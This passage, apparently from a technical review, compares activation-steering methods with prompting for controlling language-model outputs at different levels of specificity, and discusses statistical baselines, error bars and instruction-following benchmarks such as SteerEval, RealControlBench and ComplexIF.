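The same problem affects comparisons between specification levels, since base rates are much lower at L3. These are the concept scores for language features on Gemma, with the gain over the unsteered model in brackets:

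| Condition | L1 | L2 | L3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 1.16 | 0.95 | 0.14 |
| Zero-shot prompting | 2.53 (+1.37) | 2.84 (+1.89) | 2.85 (+2.71) |
| RePS | 2.87 (+1.71) | 2.36 (+1.41) | 2.07 (+1.93) |
| DiffMean | 3.12 (+1.96) | 2.70 (+1.75) | 0.14 (0.00) |

Prompting's raw score rises only slightly from L1 to L3, but its gain almost doubles. RePS's raw score falls at each level, which suggests that control weakens as the request becomes more concrete, but its gain is largest at L3, which suggests the opposite. DiffMean fails at L3 on both measures, so the base rate cannot explain its failure.

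The right measure depends on the purpose. A company that wants cheerful answers should look at the raw score, because its customers don't care whether the cheerfulness came from the steering. A researcher who wants to know what a steering vector does needs the gain over the baseline. Either measure gives the same gap between two methods at the same level, because both methods have the same baseline.

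Gains have a problem of their own when the levels differ. At L1 the unsteered model already scores 1.16, so no method can gain more than 2.84 points, while at L3 the limit is 3.86. One way to allow for this is to divide the gain by the largest gain possible:

share of possible gain = (steered score − unsteered score) / (4 − unsteered score)

As a share of the possible gain, prompting achieves 48%, 62% and 70% from L1 to L3, so its upward trend remains. RePS achieves 60%, 46% and 50%. RePS is best at L1 by both the raw score and the share of the possible gain, but best at L3 by the gain itself. The evidence that RePS does worse at more concrete levels in this domain is therefore weaker than the raw scores suggest.

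All these calculations also assume that a point means the same thing everywhere on the scale and at every level. That is doubtful, particularly because SteerEval's rubric doesn't suit exact wording. If a natural use of "hooray" gets only a 2, the highest realistic gain at L3 is much less than 3.86.

An alternative is to drop the pairings that already succeed without steering and calculate the success rate on the rest, as Fan and colleagues do in ASTEER. Suppose 30 of 100 answers are enthusiastic without steering, and 80 are enthusiastic with it, including the original 30. The raw success rate is 80% and the gain is 50 percentage points. Dropping the original 30 leaves 70 cases, and steering succeeds in 50 of them, or 71%. This equals the share of the possible gain, but it is easier to explain because it counts actual answers.

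Dropping pairs would remove far more questions at L1 than at L3, and the questions left at L1 would be the ones least suited to the behaviour. It would also hide cases in which steering removes a behaviour that was already there. And when a model's answers vary between attempts, a single unsteered answer doesn't reliably show how often the behaviour occurs without steering. If a model is enthusiastic 30% of the time on every question, a question that passes the filter still has a 30% chance of an enthusiastic answer on the next attempt, even if the steering does nothing. Generating several unsteered answers to each question would give a better estimate of this base rate.

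### How uncertain are the averages?

Xu and colleagues report their scores without error bars, which is common. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for calculating error bars, notes that most of the literature treats a test result as an exact measurement. But under random sampling, the scores from two runs of the same model can differ by more than the published gap between two models.

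Each average in SteerEval's results covers 8 concepts with 30 test questions each, or 240 responses. The usual standard error of an average is

SE = s / √n,

where s is the standard deviation of the scores and n is their number. With a standard deviation of 1.5, which is plausible for a scale from 0 to 4, the standard error would be 1.5 / √240 ≈ 0.10. A 95% confidence interval would extend about 0.19 either side of the average.

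This is far too optimistic, because the formula assumes that the 240 responses are independent, but responses for the same concept tend to succeed or fail together. If a steering vector cannot produce "self-authored" in reply to one question, it will probably fail on the other 29.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains how to correct for such clusters. The corrected formula adds a term for every pair of responses in the same cluster:

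SE(clustered) = √( SE² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄) )

Here s̄ is the overall average, and the sum covers all ordered pairs of different responses i and j from the same cluster. When scores within a cluster are usually on the same side of the average, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the correction raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34.

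When every concept has the same number of questions, a simpler method gives nearly the same answer. It averages the 30 scores for each concept and treats the eight averages as the data. If the averages have a standard deviation of 0.8, the standard error is 0.8 / √8 ≈ 0.28. With so few values, the interval should extend 2.36 standard errors either side instead of the usual 1.96, which makes it ±0.67, more than three times as wide as the first estimate.

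*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against using the usual error bars for tests with fewer than a few hundred data points. Those error bars rely on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent values approximately follows a bell curve. SteerEval's 240 responses provide only eight independent values for this purpose, well short of a few hundred.

On these assumed figures, a difference between two levels would have a margin of error of about ±0.86. RePS's concept score on Gemma falls by 0.80, from 2.87 at L1 to 2.07 at L3, which is within that margin and could be due to the particular concepts chosen. DiffMean's score falls by 2.98, from 3.12 to 0.14, which is too much to be explained by the choice of concepts. The real margins may be larger or smaller, and anyone with the individual scores could calculate them.

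Comparisons between methods can be more precise, because all the methods are tested on the same concepts and questions. Miller recommends calculating the difference on each question, then the standard error of those differences. This removes the variation due to some questions being harder for every method. If two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.5 and equal spread, the variance of the difference can fall by half compared with treating them as unrelated. For SteerEval, the differences would still need to be clustered by concept. The same approach would suit the gain over the unsteered model, and comparisons between levels could pair the concepts that belong to one chain.

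With the figures above, doubling the number of questions per concept from 30 to 60 would reduce the standard error by only about 2%, while doubling the number of concepts would reduce it by 29%. Yang and colleagues have 500 concepts for their cheaper metrics. They calculate uncertainty intervals by drawing a random set of concepts, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the result, 5,000 times. They acknowledge that these intervals leave out some sources of error, including differences between training runs and between repeated generations.

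### Choosing the steering strength

Activation-based methods have another source of uncertainty because someone has to choose the steering strength. Xu and colleagues found that the combined score is highest at a moderate strength, most clearly at L1.

SteerEval's five validation questions per concept are very few for finding the best steering strength. If the scores for one concept have a standard deviation of 1.3, the average of five has a standard error of about 0.6, so a worse strength can easily score higher than the best one by chance. The final test uses different questions, so a lucky result in the search doesn't inflate the published score, but a poor choice of strength lowers it. Prompting has no equivalent disadvantage. AxBench has the same weakness, since Wu and colleagues choose the strength on five instructions and test it on another five.

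When Yang and colleagues need a single strength, they choose one for each method using all the concepts and the same English prompts on which they report its score. This makes the choice much less noisy, but they note that the score may be slightly too high. All the concepts must also share one strength, although the best value can differ considerably between them.

SteerEval's published strengths suggest that combined scores often failed to guide the choice of strength at L3. Across the three main domains and three models, SteerEval chose a strength for DiffMean 72 times at each level. It chose 1, the lowest value in the published lists, in 56 of the 72 cases at L3 and in only one at L1. A likely explanation is that no strength produced the required feature in any of the five answers. Every combined score would then be 0, and the search would choose the weakest strength if it keeps the first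 value in a tie.

The L3 scores for DiffMean may therefore describe a model that was hardly steered. On Gemma, its answers for language features scored 3.85 for relevance and 3.66 for fluency, close to the unsteered model's 3.92 and 3.68. These good scores are not evidence that DiffMean is harmless at L3. Stronger steering probably would not have raised its concept scores much, because Xu and colleagues report that concept scores at L3 often stayed low even at strengths that damaged the answers. A curve like SteerScope's, drawn separately for each level, would show how much the method damages the answers before the required word appears, if it appears at all.

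## Does control weaken as the specification becomes more concrete?

Control weakens sharply for steering vectors once a request specifies the wording, but generally not for prompts. The table shows SteerEval's concept scores, averaged over its three main domains (language features, personality and sentiment). Each cell gives the scores for intent (L1), manner (L2) and wording (L3), in that order.

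| Method | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 1.00 / 0.97 / 0.06 | 0.67 / 0.75 / 0.05 | 0.76 / 0.80 / 0.06 |
| Zero-shot prompting | 2.66 / 3.00 / 2.76 | 2.46 / 2.54 / 2.80 | 2.60 / 2.95 / 2.42 |
| Prompting with three example pairs | 2.67 / 2.96 / 2.81 | 2.75 / 3.14 / 2.99 | 3.03 / 3.35 / 2.91 |
| PCA | 1.71 / 1.55 / 0.06 | 1.60 / 1.22 / 0.06 | 1.64 / 1.61 / 0.13 |
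| DiffMean | 3.02 / 2.90 / 0.09 | 2.67 / 2.58 / 0.13 | 2.65 / 2.73 / 0.16 |
| RePS | 3.10 / 2.91 / 2.02 | 2.91 / 2.75 / 1.17 | 2.91 / 2.87 / 1.02 |

At L3, PCA and DiffMean barely improve on no steering. RePS keeps about two thirds of its L1 score on Gemma, but only 35% to 40% on the other two models.

The average scores for DiffMean and RePS change by less than 0.2 between L1 and L2, and nearly all of the loss comes between L2 and L3. Xu and colleagues say performance degrades as the target becomes finer, which suggests a steadier decline than these averages seem to show. Each average covers 24 concepts. If the concepts' own averages have a standard deviation of 0.8, as assumed earlier, the margin of error for a difference between two levels is about ±0.46. The falls at L3 are far larger than that, but the changes from L1 to L2 could easily be chance.

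At L1, DiffMean and RePS express the concept more strongly than zero-shot prompting on all three models, but they also damage the answers more, which cancels most of the advantage. On the combined score, RePS leads zero-shot prompting at L1 by at most 0.06, and prompting with three example pairs clearly beats it on Qwen and Llama.

The averages that Xu and colleagues give for each level differ slightly from these, apparently because those averages include the fourth domain, reasoning patterns. Their overall averages cover only the three main domains. For RePS on Gemma, they report a combined score that falls from 2.94 at L1 to 1.72 at L3, whereas the three main domains give 3.02 and 1.92. The difference is small, but it changes which method wins at L1 on Gemma, where RePS narrowly beats zero-shot prompting over three domains and narrowly loses over four. Even a general aim can be hard to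 achieve with a steering vector. In reasoning patterns alone, DiffMean's L1 concept scores are between 1.22 and 1.80, compared with 3.03 to 3.31 for zero-shot prompting.

### Differences between domains

Prompting's stable average hides opposite trends. These are the concept scores for zero-shot prompting at L1 and L3:

| Domain | Gemma | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personality | 2.57 → 2.87 | 2.41 → 3.03 | 2.07 → 3.00 |
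| Sentiment | 2.87 → 2.57 | 2.67 → 2.36 | 3.12 → 2.38 |
| Language features | 2.53 → 2.85 | 2.29 → 3.00 | 2.61 → 1.89 |

As the specification becomes more concrete, prompting works better for personality and worse for sentiment on every model. One possible reason for the decline in sentiment is that an interjection like "hooray" is out of place in most answers, so models may leave it out. Another is that a single "hooray" may score too low under SteerEval's rubric.

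RePS also breaks the expected pattern in personality, where it scores higher at L2 than at L1 on all three models: 3.63 against 3.15 on Gemma, 3.05 against 2.70 on Qwen, and 3.48 against 2.91 on Llama. Most of the increase comes from the base rate, since the unsteered scores also rise by 0.34 to 0.37. Models seem to show the L2 behaviours in this domain more readily even without steering. In language features, RePS scores fall from L1 to L2 on all three models, by 0.39 to 0.69.

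### More examples and stronger steering

Adding three example pairs to the prompt raises the average concept score at every level on Qwen and Llama, but makes almost no difference on Gemma. The largest single gain is at L3, where Llama's score for language features rises from 1.89 to 2.86. Llama could evidently produce these features, but often didn't when the prompt had no examples.

Xu and colleagues also tried up to 16 examples on a few representative concepts. At L1 and L2, the first few examples brought most of the benefit. At L3, further examples usually helped less and sometimes hurt. They suggest that extra examples introduce accidental surface details, which the model may imitate instead of the required feature. This is plausible, but the test covers too few concepts to establish it.

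Increasing the steering strength doesn't make the vectors work well at L3 either. In tests on Qwen, the gains from stronger steering were smaller and less regular at L2 and L3 than at L1. Even where RePS succeeds at L3, its answers are less fluent. On Gemma, its average fluency is 3.60 at L1 and 3.03 at L3, compared with 3.70 for zero-shot prompting at L3.

The published strengths suggest that RePS may produce some phrases quite reliably and others never, which would explain its middling L3 averages. On Qwen and Llama, the search chose the lowest strength for 23 of the 48 RePS vectors at L3, but for only one of 48 at L1. As with DiffMean, this is probably because no strength worked for those concepts. In Llama's sentiment domain, the search chose the lowest strength for six of the eight L3 concepts. If those six scored 0 and the other two averaged 2.9, the average across all eight would be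 about 0.72, the reported figure.

### Low-level concepts in ASTEER

ASTEER also supports the view that vectors have more trouble with surface features. Fan and colleagues used GPT-5-nano as the judge, and it agreed well with human annotators on 600 sampled responses (κ = 0.83). The success rates, in per cent, are:

| Model | Vector | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | DiffMean | 10.3 | 24.1 | 23.1 |
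| Qwen3-1.7B | Linear classifier | 6.9 | 13.2 | 12.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B | DiffMean | 12.2 | 29.7 | 27.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Linear classifier | 14.7 | 29.8 | 26.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | DiffMean | 9.2 | 20.6 | 19.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Linear classifier | 10.4 | 24.5 | 21.8 |

In all six rows, low-level concepts succeed about half as often as middle-level ones, or slightly less. Middle-level concepts succeed slightly more often than high-level ones, which are the most abstract.

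All the rates look poor because they pool every steering strength tested (45 for DiffMean and 18 for the classifier), including many that are much too weak or much too strong. Pooling also makes the gap harder to interpret. A vector for emojis might have a low rate because it works on most prompts but only within a narrow range of strengths, or because it works on few prompts at any strength. Only the second would be a problem for someone who tunes the strength.

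DiffMean collapses at SteerEval's L3 but not on ASTEER's low-level concepts. This is probably because ASTEER's concepts, such as emojis, bold text and capital letters, can appear almost anywhere in an answer and any number of times, while an L3 request can call for a particular word, such as "self-authored", that belongs in only one or two places.

### Knowledge matters as well as level

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, compared steering with prompting on 50 behaviours in five categories. They steered Llama-3.1-8B at a single layer with vectors of the DiffMean kind, and GPT-4.1 scored the responses from 0 to 100. The averages for four of the categories were:

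| Category | Example | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | Neuroticism | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour | Sycophancy | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Archetypes | Pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Steering does badly at making a model answer as Marie Curie, and concreteness cannot explain this because the request leaves the wording entirely open. Bas and Novak argue that steering vectors can shift a model's dispositions but cannot supply facts. Speaking as Curie requires knowing that she discovered radium, and adding a vector may not make the model use that knowledge.

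Their explanation is reasonable, but the model does have the knowledge, since prompting the same model works well. A prompt contains Curie's name, and the model can recall the rest from that. A vector built from average activations may convey only something like "a famous scientist is speaking". If so, public figures are like exact phrases in that the intervention must pick out one item from many similar ones.

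Some results are also hard to reconcile. In a separate test of different steering strengths, Bas and Novak report that archetypes and formatting reached the highest peak scores and personality traits peaked lower, the reverse of the pattern in the table. Steering also scored far lower than prompting on average relevance (44.0 versus about 80) and coherence (49.3 versus about 88). A score of 90.8 for a personality trait may therefore include many answers that show the trait but ignore the question.

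The fifth category, style and formatting, had mixed results. Steering worked for double spacing but often produced capital letters less frequently than prompting did. Both are concrete surface features that a program can check, so results can vary widely within one specification level.

### Five surface constraints

This variation is much clearer in *RealControlBench* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which tested five constraints that would all count as L3 requests: write entirely in lower case, use exactly one sentence, use no commas, end with a question, and end with the sentence "Hope this helps!"

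To build each vector, they took 100 questions and compared the model's activations with and without the instruction, at the last token before the answer begins. They then gave the model 200 new questions without the instruction and added the vector. A response passed if a program confirmed the constraint and an LLM judge found the answer coherent and adequate. One of their methods, contrastive activation addition (CAA), uses the same calculation as DiffMean. Its success rates, in per cent, are compared here with those for prompting:

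| Constraint | CAA, Qwen3-8B | CAA, Llama-3.1-8B | CAA, Gemma-2-9B | Prompting, all three models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower case | 85 | 80.5 | 89 | 88.5–97.5 |
| One sentence | 67 | 28 | 13 | 86–94 |
| No commas | 29 | 20 | 59 | 91–95 |
| Question at the end | 9 | 3.5 | 6 | 89–94 |
| "Hope this helps!" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 91.5–97.5 |

On Gemma, CAA slightly beats prompting at writing in lower case but never produces the fixed ending. Every other activation-based method also scored 0% on the fixed ending, on every model. Cai and colleagues tried three layers and five strengths for CAA and the other methods that add one vector. They chose the best setting on the same 200 questions used for the reported results, which favours steering, but no setting produced the fixed ending.

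All five requests are concrete, so concreteness itself cannot explain why the vectors fail. The constraints differ in where they apply. Lower case applies to every word, so a constant push in one direction suits it, but a closing question has to come at the end of the answer. On Qwen, CAA reduced the share of answers ending with a question from 16% without steering to 9%.

The comma constraint also applies throughout an answer, but a single comma breaks it, so a vector can have a strong, steady effect and still fail the check. If an ordinary answer would have ten commas and the vector independently prevented each one with a probability of 90%, only 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of the answers would have none.

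### Decisions about using tools

Cai and colleagues also steered decisions about tools, which are outside programs a model can call, for example to look up the weather. Depending on the case, the right decision is to call a tool, ask the user for missing information, or decline because no suitable tool exists. After the model asks or declines, a scripted second turn supplies the missing information or tool, and the model should then make the call. Follow-up success requires both the first decision and the later call to be right.

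On Qwen3-8B, steering with PCA gave the right first decision in 42.0% of cases, compared with 40.5% for prompting and 32.0% with no steering. But its follow-up success was 16.3%, compared with 24.5% for prompting. The vector remains active during the second turn, so a vector that makes the model more likely to ask for information still does so after the user has provided it, when asking again would be a mistake.

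The pattern is weaker on the other models. On Gemma, prompting scored 65.7% on the first decision and 45.3% on the follow-up, while no steering method exceeded 46.3% on the first or 26.5% on the second. In longer conversations, the best steering method beat prompting on all three models, but both usually failed. Out of 600 conversations, the best steering method succeeded in 63 on Qwen, 42 on Llama and 7 on Gemma, compared with 57, 28 and 6 for prompting.

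### Why do vectors fail at exact wording?

Xu and colleagues connect the failure to Marr's levels, arguing that more specific requests need deeper processing. But the same models usually meet the same requests when they are given in a prompt, so the failure must be at least partly due to how vectors work.

The rarity of L3 features may also weaken control, but the results for lower case suggest that it isn't the main cause. Unsteered models never wrote a whole answer in lower case or ended one with "Hope this helps!". Steering produced lower case in at least 79% of answers, but never produced the closing phrase.

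A more promising explanation is that a constant vector cannot place one phrase once. Suppose an answer has 100 tokens and steering gives "hooray" the same probability p of appearing at each one. The probability that it appears exactly once is

100 × p × (1 − p)⁹⁹,

which is highest when p is 0.01. Even then, only 37% of answers have one "hooray". Another 37% have none, and 26% have more than one. Raising p to 0.05 puts the word in over 99% of answers, but with an average of five per answer.

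Real steering is less crude, because the later layers combine the vector with the context. They can make "hooray" more likely after "You passed" than after "Check the". But the intervention keeps applying the same vector after the word appears.

This account fits the fixed ending well, but it doesn't fully explain DiffMean's failure in SteerEval. If the only problem were where to place "hooray", the model should overuse the word at high strengths, which would raise its concept score and lower its fluency. Xu and colleagues instead found that the concept score often stayed low even when steering damaged the answer, so the vector apparently wasn't making the word more likely.

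The cause may be how DiffMean computes its vector. For example, the matching answer might be "You passed, hooray! Now check the tyres" and the non-matching answer "You passed! Now check the tyres". A language model processes text from left to right, so its activations for "You passed" are identical in both. The difference between the averages comes entirely from later tokens, when the model has already processed "hooray" or something different. The vector may therefore represent the state after reading "hooray" rather than the state that leads the model to write it. The vector is also weak because most of the tokens are the same. Neither problem is serious for enthusiasm, because the tone affects most of the answer and enthusiastic text tends to continue enthusiastically.

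The RePS results support this explanation. RePS also adds one constant vector at one layer, but its training directly increases the probability of answers that contain the feature. Its L3 scores are 6 to 22 times DiffMean's, though well below prompting's. A constant vector can evidently produce some exact phrases if it is trained to do so.

Cai and colleagues' vectors avoid the left-to-right problem because they are taken just before the answer starts, when the instruction is already in the prompt. In Qwen3-8B, 650 of the 1,152 attention heads (the components that carry information between tokens) had activations that perfectly separated prompts with the fixed-ending instruction from prompts without it, on 40 test examples. Steering through a selection of such heads still achieved 0%. Cai and colleagues note that the heads may differ only because of superficial features of the prompt. Activations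 can also encode the presence of an instruction without encoding its exact words, since the model can retrieve those from the prompt when it reaches the end of the answer. A steered model can't do this because its prompt doesn't contain the instruction.

Their appendix expresses this advantage mathematically. A prompt changes the activations at the current token, which a vector could in principle copy, and it also changes what later layers can read from earlier tokens. Let Dₖ be the contribution of that extra context at layer k, and let K be an upper limit on what the best allowed vector could gain over copying the prompt's local change. The prompt is then at least as effective as any such vector if

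ΣDₖ ≥ K.

The result assumes that the prompt's local change points partly in a useful direction, and that the vector is no larger than this change. It also covers steering at only one token, whereas the experiments steer at every token. Cai and colleagues therefore do not present it as a validated explanation of their experimental findings.

### Varying the strength from token to token

A direct test of the placement explanation would fix the layer and let the strength vary. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) come close to this in *Steer Like the LLM*. They first measured how a prompt changes a model's activations, by running the same response through the model with and without the instruction and taking the difference. For a prompt that asked for sycophancy (flattering agreement), the difference was large at some tokens and almost zero at others. It was consistently larger at sentence boundaries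 and at points where the response could either turn sycophantic or not.

Their method imitates this by calculating a separate strength for each token. In place of h + αv, the steered activation is

h + α λ(h) v, where λ(h) = max(0, w·h + b).

Training sets the vectors w and v and the number b. Suppose w·h + b is 2 at the end of a sentence and −1 in the middle of a word. With α = 1, the method adds 2v at the end of the sentence and nothing in the middle of the word.

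Heyman and Vandeputte tested this on formatting instructions from IFEval, such as avoiding commas or putting the whole response in quotation marks. These are the percentages of instructions followed, for methods trained to make successful responses more probable:

| Method | Phi-3-mini | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction or steering | 11.9 | 10.6 | 6.8 | 11.4 |
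| One layer, constant strength | 11.6 | 10.7 | 19.0 | 13.4 |
| One layer, varying strength | 62.8 | 54.9 | 62.7 | 66.1 |
| All layers, constant strength | 61.9 | 36.9 | 69.2 | 50.4 |
| All layers, varying strength | 69.0 | 68.7 | 61.1 | 71.9 |
| Prompting | 72.5 | 66.8 | 61.8 | 85.7 |

Within one layer, varying the strength adds 44 to 53 points. The same change added less for general traits, at 10 to 18 points out of 100 at equal coherence, when Heyman and Vandeputte steered models to be evil, sycophantic or prone to hallucination. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different models and measures. Still, the placement explanation predicts a smaller gain for traits, because a trait can spread over a whole answer, while many formats depend on doing the right thing at a few tokens.

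However, a constant vector in every layer does far better than one in a single layer, and on Mistral it beats every other method in the table. Heyman and Vandeputte suggest that later layers redistribute the constant vector's effect to the appropriate tokens. Bas and Novak's study, SteerEval and most of *RealControlBench*'s methods steer at only one layer, so some of their failures may result from that choice. The layer comparison also fixed the overall strength α at 1. Tuning α might have helped the single-layer constant vector, although training had already set the vector's size.

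It is also unclear whether varying the strength would solve the problem of exact phrases. The method learns one vector for each type of instruction, so it cannot distinguish a request for two sections from a request for three. Heyman and Vandeputte therefore also report results without the five types that need such details. Without them, varying the strength in one layer beats prompting on Phi-3-mini (69.7% against 67.6%) and Mistral (72.6% against 63.4%). But one of the excluded types is ending with an exact phrase, the type closest to "Hope this helps!"

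A single direction may be too limited for some formats, no matter how well its strength is adjusted. When Heyman and Vandeputte trained the method to reproduce the prompt's effect on the activations, the match barely improved for several instruction types. The prompt apparently changed the activations in ways that scaling one vector could not reproduce.

Combining the prompt with the constant vector worked better than prompting alone. Adding the vector in one layer raised the success rate from 72.5% to 78.9% on Phi-3-mini and from 61.8% to 77.6% on Mistral, although on Phi-3-mini the vector had not helped by itself. Perhaps the prompt determines what the model has to write and where, and the vector makes the model more likely to do it. Varying the vector's strength raised the rates further, to 89.8% on Phi-3-mini and 85.5% on Mistral, but average coherence on Mistral fell from 81.5 to 75.5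 out of 100.

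## Do the findings hold for mixed requests and current models?

SteerEval tested 2024 models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on single-turn requests for one concept. Real requests often mix specification levels. For example, the new driver might ask for motorway advice that is encouraging (L1), uses short examples (L2) and ends with "You are ready for this" (L3). Such requirements, usually called constraints, can conflict. To be more encouraging (L1), a model might add "Good luck!" after the required last sentence, which would break the L3 constraint.

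Several benchmarks from 2026 test mixed requests on larger and newer models. They all use prompts, so they can't show whether steering vectors still fail at exact wording in these models.

### Per-constraint and whole-request accuracy

Per-constraint accuracy is the share of all constraints that a model's responses meet. Whole-request accuracy is the share of responses that meet every constraint. Suppose a model is encouraging in 90% of its answers, uses short examples in 90%, and gets the last sentence right in 80%. Its per-constraint accuracy is about 87%. If the failures are independent, so that one failure makes another neither more nor less likely, its whole-request accuracy is

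0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.648, or about 65%.

Correlated failures change this figure. Out of 100 answers, 10 are not encouraging, 10 lack short examples and 20 have the wrong ending. Whole-request accuracy depends on how these faults are spread:

| How the faults are spread | Answers that meet all three constraints |
|---|---|
| No answer has more than one fault | 60% |
| The faults are independent | 65% |
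| 5 answers are refusals with all three faults, and the other faults are independent | 72% |
| All the faults fall in the same 20 answers | 80% |

Per-constraint accuracy is 87% in every row, but the user would have to correct twice as many answers in the top row as in the bottom one. An average can also hide complete failure on one constraint. A model that always meets two constraints and never meets the third has a per-constraint accuracy of 67% and a whole-request accuracy of zero.

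*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) measured per-constraint and whole-request accuracy for 15 models, using requests with 1 to 12 constraints that a program checked. With eight constraints, the models met 40.7% of the individual constraints but met all eight in only 5.7% of responses. Whole-request accuracy fell below 50% at seven constraints for GPT-5.5, the strongest model, and at three or fewer for 12 of the 15 models.

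The correlation between failures on two constraints averaged only 0.067, but it was much higher when both constraints depended on the same feature of the text. For example, it was 0.50 for sentence count and an acrostic, because a response with the wrong number of sentences breaks both. Vasileva concludes that failures are nearly independent and that a model's accuracy on whole requests is roughly the product of its accuracy rates on the individual constraints.

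However, that product can't be calculated from the overall average. If eight independent constraints were each met 40.7% of the time, all eight would be met less than 0.1% of the time, far below the observed 5.7%. The gap exists partly because the average combines strong and weak models, and partly because some responses fail nearly every constraint at once. For instance, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 refused about half of the achievable requests that they failed.

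### Which constraints fail?

Purpura, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing Instruction-Following*, scored each constraint separately. Their 4,000 prompts ask for a text such as a marketing email or an internal memo about one of eight products, and add between 1 and 20 constraints from a list of 21. Programs check formatting, vocabulary and sentence structure, while GPT-4o-mini judges qualities such as tone and support for claims. These are some of the success rates across seven models from 2025 or earlier:

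| Constraint | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Keep to a given tone | 99.2% | 99.95% |
| Respond in JSON, a structured data format | 97.2% | 100% |
| Use given keywords | 88.3% | 99.2% |
| Avoid superlatives without evidence | 66.0% | 78.6% |
| Reach a given level of reading ease | 41.7% | 80.5% |
| Organise the body into lists with dashes | 7.0% | 98.6% |

The concreteness of a request does not reliably predict its difficulty here. JSON and lists with dashes are both exact formats, but every model could produce JSON, while some rarely produced the lists. RealControlBench found a similarly wide spread in how well steering vectors met different surface constraints.

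The tone scores are probably too high. The judge rates each response from 0 to 10, and any score of 5 or more counts as success, even though 5 is neutral on the rubric. There is also no unsteered baseline. All seven models used positive language at least 99.5% of the time, but a marketing email would normally be positive.

Some constraints did compete. In four of the models, responses that used the required keywords tended to miss the target for reading ease, with correlations between −0.28 and −0.34. The reading-ease formula penalises long words, and the keywords included "noise cancellation" and "mindfulness".

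The effect of a constraint's position in the list varied by model. The Llama, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models followed early constraints more reliably, while Mixtral, Gemini and Claude did better on later ones. But only a prompt with 20 constraints has a twentieth position, so the scores for late positions come entirely from long lists, and the effect of position can't be fully separated from the effect of the number of constraints. Vasileva shuffled the order of constraints and found almost no relationship between position and success.

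Compliance fluctuated on prompts with 7 to 15 constraints and fell for nearly all models on prompts with more than 15. For this comparison, Purpura and colleagues measure the average share of constraints that each response meets, although they call it prompt-level accuracy. A response that meets 18 of 20 constraints scores 90%, even if the user needs all 20.

### How ComplexIF creates conversations

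Xu, Chen and colleagues introduced ComplexIF in *COMPLEXIF* (November 2026). It spreads constraints over a conversation. Programs check one set of its tasks, and the other set is scored by rubric.

For the program-checked split, a language model takes a request from an existing dataset and removes any demands about format, leaving only the topic. The pipeline then draws one to three constraints from IFBench. A model playing the user plans a conversation of 4 to 10 user turns, and a rewriting step works each constraint into one of the user's messages. If the rewriting changes a number or a quoted phrase, a program discards the task.

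GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 then plays the assistant, while the simulated user adapts its messages to the replies. The assistant gets up to eight attempts at the final answer, and the task stays in the benchmark only if at least one attempt meets every constraint, which removes impossible combinations of constraints. A model under test receives the earlier messages and replies and writes only the final answer.

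In one conversation, the user asks for a poem in which an explanation follows every quoted phrase. Two turns later, the user adds that the last word of each sentence must begin the next one. In the final message, the user asks for a revision but doesn't repeat either rule. Claude Opus 4.6 followed the first rule but broke the second by ending one sentence with "sea" and beginning the next with "Sea-light", so it failed the task.

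The rubric split starts from AdvancedIF, a collection of human-written prompts with yes/no criteria. Claude Opus 4.6 writes a new task and new criteria with the same structure, covering matters such as tone, persona and audience. Programs check 2,044 of the 10,003 criteria, and three LLM judges score the rest.

In one task, the system prompt (instructions given before the conversation) limits the assistant's knowledge of social media trends to early 2023 and requires it to say so when asked about later trends. The user asks what is popular in June 2024. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept the requested tone but presented its advice as current, so it met five of the six criteria and failed the task.

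These are the results for all 14 models, in per cent:

| Model | Program-checked: whole request | Program-checked: per constraint | Rubric: whole request | Rubric: per criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48.4 | 61.6 | 72.9 | 92.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36.2 | 50.5 | 70.9 | 92.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.5 | 43.9 | 76.5 | 94.5 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 28.8 | 42.7 | 64.0 | 91.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 27.5 | 40.2 | 65.3 | 91.0 |
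| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26.2 | 38.3 | 71.5 | 92.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25.6 | 38.4 | 69.7 | 93.1 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 23.5 | 36.1 | 61.8 | 90.0 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 22.2 | 34.1 | 63.7 | 90.8 |
| Qwen3.5 35B-A3B | 20.1 | 31.8 | 61.8 | 89.8 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 18.2 | 30.4 | 60.1 | 88.8 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 15.8 | 27.3 | 56.8 | 88.5 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 14.8 | 26.6 | 53.0 | 87.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 11.9 | 23.7 | 55.4 | 86.6 |

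### Are the strongest models weaker on format or on meaning?

Every model in the table did much worse on the program-checked constraints, which mostly concern format, than on the rubric criteria. On average, the models met 37.5% of the constraints and 90.6% of the criteria. But the two splits are very different, so these results don't show that format is harder than meaning in general.

The program-checked constraints are unusually demanding. One requires a story of 26 sentences that begin with the letters A to Z in order, and 12 of the 14 models failed it in all 369 attempts. Ordinary format requests can be much easier. When prompted, even older and smaller models met each of RealControlBench's five surface constraints at least 86% of the time. Many rubric criteria, by contrast, are easy to meet by accident. For example, the social media task includes a criterion against disparaging competitors,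 which most answers would probably meet even if the prompt didn't mention it.

Whole-request scores are even harder to compare because a program-checked task has one to three constraints, while a rubric task has a median of six criteria. The rubric split also includes some format criteria, such as a required emoji.

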